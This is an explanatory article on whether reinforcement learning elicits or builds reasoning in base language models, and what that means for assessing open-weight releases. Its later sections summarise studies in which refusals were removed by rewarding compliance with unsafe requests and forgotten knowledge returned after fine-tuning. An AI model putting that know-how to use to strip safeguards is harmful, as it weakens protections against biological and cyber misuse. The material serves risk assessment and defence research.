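Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would get about 23% of the problems right at least once in 256 tries, and 64% in 1,024. A language model can do better than that without solving any of the problems, by guessing plausible numbers.

To address this problem, Yue and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer AIME 2024 problems without any working and removed those it occasionally got right. The base model still overtook the trained one on the 18 problems that remained. When they checked solutions to the hardest problems by hand, the trained model had a sound solution for four out of six, about the same as the base model. The base model also overtook the trained one on programming problems, which are a stronger check because a program that passes a full set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

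It can be hard to tell sound solutions from lucky ones. Yue and colleagues give a base model's solution to an AIME problem about 900 residents who own various items as an example of correct reasoning. After several failed attempts, the model finds the right formula, but it adds the four ownership totals to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and later writes 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it still reaches the correct answer, 73.

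A sound solution from a base model proves that RLVR was not needed to produce it. On an old test such as MATH-500, though, the model may have memorized the solution.

Failures are weaker evidence than successes, because a model could fail a problem 256 times in a row and still have about a 1% chance of solving it on each try. Whether an ability counts as latent also depends on the number of tries. In the made-up test, the trained model would solve the 20 problems it seems to have lost if it had tens of thousands of tries.

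Many of the solutions that training seems to add are not rare in the base model's samples. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable token, but solved after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 at least once in 64 samples, and a single sample was correct 23.5% of the time.

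### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

With pass@k, somebody has to recognise the correct answer among hundreds. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get one good answer from a base model without an answer key. They start from the idea that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model, making its likely answers more likely, and they do the sharpening directly. If *p* is the probability that the base model gives to a complete answer, they aim to sample answers in proportion to

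*p*^α, with α = 4

An answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a solution can open in two ways. Opening A leads to one solution, with a probability of 0.44. Opening B leads to two, with a probability of 0.28 each. With α = 2, lowering the temperature weights the openings by 0.44² and 0.56² at the first step, so A is picked only 38% of the time. Sharpening whole answers weights them by 0.44² and 0.28² + 0.28², so A is picked 55% of the time. Karan and Du argue that this matters for reasoning because a likely first step can lead only to unlikely, and often wrong, solutions.

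Nobody can list every possible answer, so they approximate the sharpened distribution with a standard statistical method called Metropolis–Hastings:

1. The base model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program compares the old and new versions using the base model's own probabilities, corrected for how likely each rewrite was. It always accepts a version that scores better on this comparison, and sometimes accepts a worse one.
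4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block. Later rewrites can still reach back into earlier blocks.

Karan and Du compared this power sampling with GRPO training on MATH problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct is an instruction-tuned model from Microsoft. Scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
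|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH-500 for both Qwen models and beat it on programming, which was not part of the GRPO training. It also kept the variety of the base model's outputs. With many attempts per problem on MATH-500, it solved more problems than GRPO and eventually matched the base model.

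Low temperature alone supplies 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained on MATH-500 with power sampling. That gain is also measured from the familiar low starting score. Wu and colleagues measured the same model at 72.2% without a chat template, only 2.6 points below the power-sampling result. The largest advantage over GRPO, 59.8 points with Phi on HumanEval, comes from comparison with a GRPO run that left the model worse than it started. The two Qwen models also have identical untrained scores on both HumanEval and GPQA, which looks like a copying error.

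The method takes much more compute than ordinary sampling. For answers of 679 tokens, the average on MATH-500, it generates about 8.84 times as many tokens. With blocks of the same size, this multiple grows in proportion to the length of the answer, so an answer of 3,072 tokens would take about 40 times as many. To reduce the computation, later work chooses more carefully where to rewrite. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) starts its rewrites where the model's next-token prediction is most uncertain, and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) likewise concentrates the rewriting on uncertain positions.

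Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) retested power sampling on two Qwen3 base models and Llama-3.2-3B in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* and found much smaller benefits. On MATH-500, power sampling scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, while reinforcement learning added about 13 points to each model. On AIME 2024 and 2025, power sampling brought no consistent gain. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and more responses ended in repetition.

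The two papers conflict less than they first appear to, because Zhang and colleagues started from a sensible temperature, which left power sampling less to improve. Both suggest that sharpening makes a base model more reliable on problems of moderate difficulty. On hard problems, the most probable solution is often wrong, so making it more probable doesn't help.

### Borrowing the trained model's decisions

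Zhang and colleagues next tried to find out which of the trained model's choices mattered. GRPO had raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. The researchers had the base model write the answers and intervened in different ways:

| How the answer is written | Score on one try |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
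| Same opening, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Same opening, with the trained model's top token wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

Opening the base model's answer with the word "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain from training. The word contains no mathematics, so this is one of the clearest cases of elicitation in this literature. Using the trained model's token wherever the two models disagreed recovered 90.5% of the gain. The method worked nearly as well for Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, where it reached 57.5%, compared with 46.2% before training and 59.3% after.

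The models disagreed on only about 4% of tokens, but the answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so the trained model made roughly 250 choices per answer. Those choices might include the idea that solves the problem. The base model could evidently continue well from a good choice, but could not make enough good choices by itself. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not replace the trained model's choices.

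In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) separate how to carry out a reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, from when to do it. They sorted the sentences in a trained model's solutions into 5 to 15 kinds of step. For each kind they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal activity. The base model then wrote the solutions without copying tokens from the trained model. Wherever the two models favoured different next tokens, the trained model's activity determined which vector to apply.

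These are MATH-500 scores for six of their nine pairs of models, in percent:

| Base model | Training of the other model | Base | Steered | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 27.3 | 36.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 |
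| Qwen2.5-32B | R1's solutions | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1's solutions | 32.3 | 33.1 | 94.0 |

Across three mathematics tests, steering recovered about 76% of the gain from reinforcement learning but only 11% of the gain from distillation. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones. In control tests, random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering, and applying the wrong kind of step lost most of the benefit.

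The result covers fewer models than the title suggests. All four models trained with reinforcement learning came from Qwen2.5. The only Llama pair used distillation, and steering barely helped, so the experiment can't show whether Llama base models can perform the same steps. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may not have captured what distillation changed.

Steering may also have corrected an ordinary fault. The untrained 32-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 7-billion-parameter one on both MATH-500 and GSM8K (69.5% versus 71.5% on the latter). A larger model of the same family is unlikely to be worse at grade-school arithmetic, so something else, such as the prompt or a failure to finish answers, probably lowered its scores.

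In both of these experiments, a trained model chose when and how to help. Morris and colleagues generated answers without a separate trained model and instead changed a few of the answering model's own parameters. Most of their models were instruction-tuned, but they also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model. Training 392 numbers raised its average over six mathematics tests from 37.2% to 52.8%, about 70% of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters. Training 196 numbers did not improve its MATH-500 score.

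Llama 3 models also improved, but they typically needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen2.5 for the same result. With 100 trained parameters, a three-billion-parameter Llama reached 60% on GSM8K, while a Qwen model of the same size averaged 74%. The small size of these updates supports the elicitation explanation for both families. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already had the knowledge and that the update mainly changes style, for example by making answers longer.

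### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability

In ordinary RLVR, a model learns nothing from problems it never solves. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which introduces problems in a planned order of difficulty, can get around this limit. The paper tests whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model could not, given the same large number of tries.

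In controlled experiments, training has produced gains that repeated sampling from the base model did not match. Zhang, Neubig and Yue's small models solved more problems within 128 tries after training on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher than the base model's best of 16 tries after Wu and colleagues trained it with correct rewards. Longer training can also help. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under a lenient checker, so better formatting alone does not explain the gain.

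The most interesting evidence is about combining skills. A model may be able to do two things separately but never do one after the other. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins existing problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Models trained on pairs of problems did much better on chains of three than models trained on the original problems. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69.4% rather than 40.3%, and the 30-billion-parameter model 78.4% rather than 58.5%. Keeping better track of intermediate results over a long answer could account for part of this gain, since the individual problems were not new in kind.

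*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) distinguishes the length of a solution from its structure using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. It represents each solution as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and produced tree shapes absent from training. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and remained unreliable on some lopsided ones. Pass@k would not capture these differences because it measures only whether a model reached the target.

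Other experiments found little or no such transfer. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but the models usually failed problems that required both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a different strategy from the one they had practised. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. This asymmetry may partly explain why the experiments disagree.

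Earlier training seems to matter too. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that learned several kinds of algebra problem through supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then extended the skill to problems with three to five parts, but only if the fine-tuning examples had included some two-part problems. Without them, the models did not improve, even though they could solve every part separately. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with work by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

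Even the positive results therefore start from something the model could already do. But a model that has the component skills and never combines them, even in hundreds of tries, does not yet have the combined skill in any useful sense. When reinforcement learning produces that skill, it builds it from latent components, so "elicitation" describes only part of the result.

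## What these results imply for judging open-weight models

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights (its parameters) for anyone to download needs to know what other people could make the model do, and how cheaply. Whether a short training run brings out a skill or builds it from parts matters less to that decision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that nobody can recall published weights, and estimates that leading closed models are less than a year ahead of leading open-weight ones.

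The s1 result is a reason to doubt that a model is safe to publish just because it does badly at some dangerous task in the developer's tests. Muennighoff and colleagues raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0% with about seven GPU hours of training, so a low score at release does not limit what a downloaded copy can do a day later. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite s1 for this reason in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They call such untapped potential a "capability overhang" and warn that researchers understand it poorly in open-weight models.

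The warning holds even if the skill was not latent. A model that learns a dangerous skill from a thousand examples is as much of a problem as one that had the skill all along. Whether the skill was latent matters more for predicting which subjects a model can learn from a thousand examples.

### Seven GPU hours compared with 2.4 million

A rough estimate shows how small s1's training was next to the pretraining of its starting model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Alibaba has given 18 trillion tokens as the size of Qwen2.5's pretraining text, so for 32 billion parameters:

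6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

If an H100 processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, about 40% of its peak, pretraining took around 2.4 million GPU hours, roughly 340,000 times as many as s1's fine-tuning. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but an error that size would hardly matter here.

Compute is a poor measure of how much fine-tuning changes a model, because the content of the examples matters so much. With the same thousand questions, R1's solutions improved s1's starting model far more than Gemini's did, while 100,000 ordinary solutions made it worse. The seven hours also exclude the work of the stronger model that wrote the solutions, and an attacker could get such solutions cheaply or for free.

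### From mathematics to dangerous subjects

Mathematics suits minimal training unusually well. A program can check the answers, the web has many worked problems, and developers often add more during mid-training. Many dangerous tasks depend on specialised facts and practical experience that people rarely write down. LIMO gained little on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions often require graduate-level knowledge, and minimal training could also add little in a hazardous field.

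A high test score is also far from actual harm. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path, with technical and practical barriers throughout.

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained copies of the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker who had expert staff and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

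The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they added reinforcement learning on specialist questions and gave the model access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from public competitions.

Biology scores rose substantially, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could use the browser. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model was still worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one internal biology test and lower on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio,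 it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1.

Cybersecurity scores barely changed. The gain on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error, and no version of the model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on successful attempts by a stronger model, the closest thing to s1's method, and saw no improvement.

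Reinforcement learning barely improved gpt-oss at hacking puzzles, even though a program can check them as easily as a sum. Checkable answers therefore don't seem to explain when training helps. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had already been through extensive training of this kind. Shao and colleagues found that Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen models also hardly improved under any reward. By contrast, s1 started from a model that had not learned to reason at length. Cheap training may achieve most where the developer has left out some training, so an assessor should worry more about a lightly trained model than its scores alone would suggest.

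The study could have underestimated the risk, because its training sets were fairly small, its software tools were simple, and OpenAI was assessing its own product without releasing the fine-tuned weights for others to check. However, Wallace and colleagues probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models, because they did not give those models the same training.

Few developers have published anything similar. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model with reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such tests as uncommon. In a more recent study, RAND researchers found that several open-weight models were about as capable as frontier models and that their safeguards were easy and inexpensive to remove. This confirms that refusals offer little protection,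 but the study didn't measure how much capability further training could add.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can still answer them, so refusal is a clear case of latent ability. Developers have also tried to make models forget dangerous material, but according to Casper and colleagues, independent testers can undo even the best of these methods with several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

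In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried leaving the material out of training. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology topics that could be relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents and 9% of the mid-training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the total compute. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. On questions about the missing topics, they did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately.

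The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about those topics, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This took about 34 GPU hours, nearly five times as many as s1, for a model about a fifth of the size. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly disabled those safeguards but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge.

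In the mathematics experiments, training on a thousand solutions sharply raised the scores of Qwen, which had been pretrained on huge amounts of mathematics. But the filtered models were pretrained on very little about their missing subject, and training on more than 24,000 documents did not make up for it. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found the same pattern in their small synthetic models, where reinforcement learning could not extend a skill to a kind of story that was missing from pretraining.

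O'Brien and colleagues are cautious about how much protection this gives. They expect the shortage of good training text to be a bigger obstacle than the number of fine-tuning steps, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. The documents and test they used, fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material, cost over $200,000 to produce. Their models were small and trained only until the unfiltered version got half the standard test right. That test covers factual knowledge, not the ability to plan or carry out a project. Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone supplies with the question, and none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

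Filtering has failed elsewhere. Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025), in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, report that in a model trained on DNA sequences, filtered knowledge returned after very little fine-tuning. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining text for harmful content and roughly halved several biology datasets, but a lot of biology data remained. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. Casper and colleagues think the evidence so far favours filtering out a whole scientific field over filtering out niche topics or tendencies such as toxicity.

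### Test scores that mislead an assessor

Some test scores overstate what a model knows. WMDP-Bio, the public test used in *Deep Ignorance*, has four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%, but always choosing the longest option scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

They still ran into a puzzle much like the one about wrong labels on MATH-500. They trained models on deliberately false documents about the missing topics, hoping to make them more resistant, but the filtered models' scores often went up, even though false documents should not teach correct facts. The researchers suspect that this training made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the questions. An assessor who looked only at the scores might have reported a latent danger.

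Leaked questions can cause the same mistake. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can finish more than half of the MATH-500 questions from memory, so a high score after light training overstates what it could do with new problems. Wallace and colleagues guarded against this by blocking websites with solutions to their hacking puzzles and having specialists write up laboratory procedures that were not available online.

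For a release decision, mistaking a capable model for a weak one is worse than the opposite mistake. The released gpt-oss scored zero on questions that it could answer well once it stopped refusing. A bad prompt can be just as misleading. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored zero with DeepSeek's template.

A disappointing fine-tuning run does not prove that a model is harmless. Sun and colleagues made Qwen worse with 100 examples and far better with 1,000, so a team stopping at 100 would have concluded that this kind of training did not work. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints with the same score also responded very differently to the same rewards. A worst-case test therefore needs several amounts and kinds of training, and even its best result is only a lower limit on what an attacker might achieve.

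A low starting score matters less for judging open-weight models than for the dispute over spurious rewards, because an assessor can largely ignore the size of the gain and look at the highest score any version of the model reaches on unseen questions.

### How rules and company frameworks treat fine-tuning

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. For s1's starting model, a third would be about 800,000 GPU hours by the estimate above, more than 100,000 times what s1 used.

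Modifiers who don't know and can't estimate the original model's training compute use a fixed threshold instead. The law firm Freshfields puts this threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The lower threshold is about 3,300 times the compute used in s1's fine-tuning.

The rule is a reasonable way to decide who has to file documents, since it spares the many people who make small changes to a model, but it would be a bad guide to how much a model's abilities have changed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the underlying test as a significant change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which the Commission would assess case by case, with the one-third figure as a presumption. On that reading, a modification that uses little compute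 but has large effects could still count. Under the FAQ's wording, it would be much less likely to count.

The threshold also applies only to modifications by someone other than the original provider. The law firm Orrick's summary, *EU Commission* (2025), explains that any further training by the original provider belongs to the same model, however much computation it takes. Anyone else who modifies a systemic-risk model and crosses the threshold takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

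OpenAI's policy is closer to what the s1 result implies is needed. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. The company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case modified versions and concluded that they did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers a model to significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

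Meta's releases show why a framework designed for closed models is hard to apply to open ones. *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) rated a closed model as high risk in some areas before mitigations, and Meta released the model because the mitigations reduced that risk. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can switch off external filters and retrain the model. In October 2026, Meta published the weights of a related model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports extra safety training and states that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. It gives no results from adversarial fine-tuning, though it promises a full evaluation report.

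The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) notes that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. It proposes a separate safety margin for them because developers lose most of their controls at release. The mathematics results suggest this margin would have to be wide, and that developers should apply it to the best fine-tuned version they can make.
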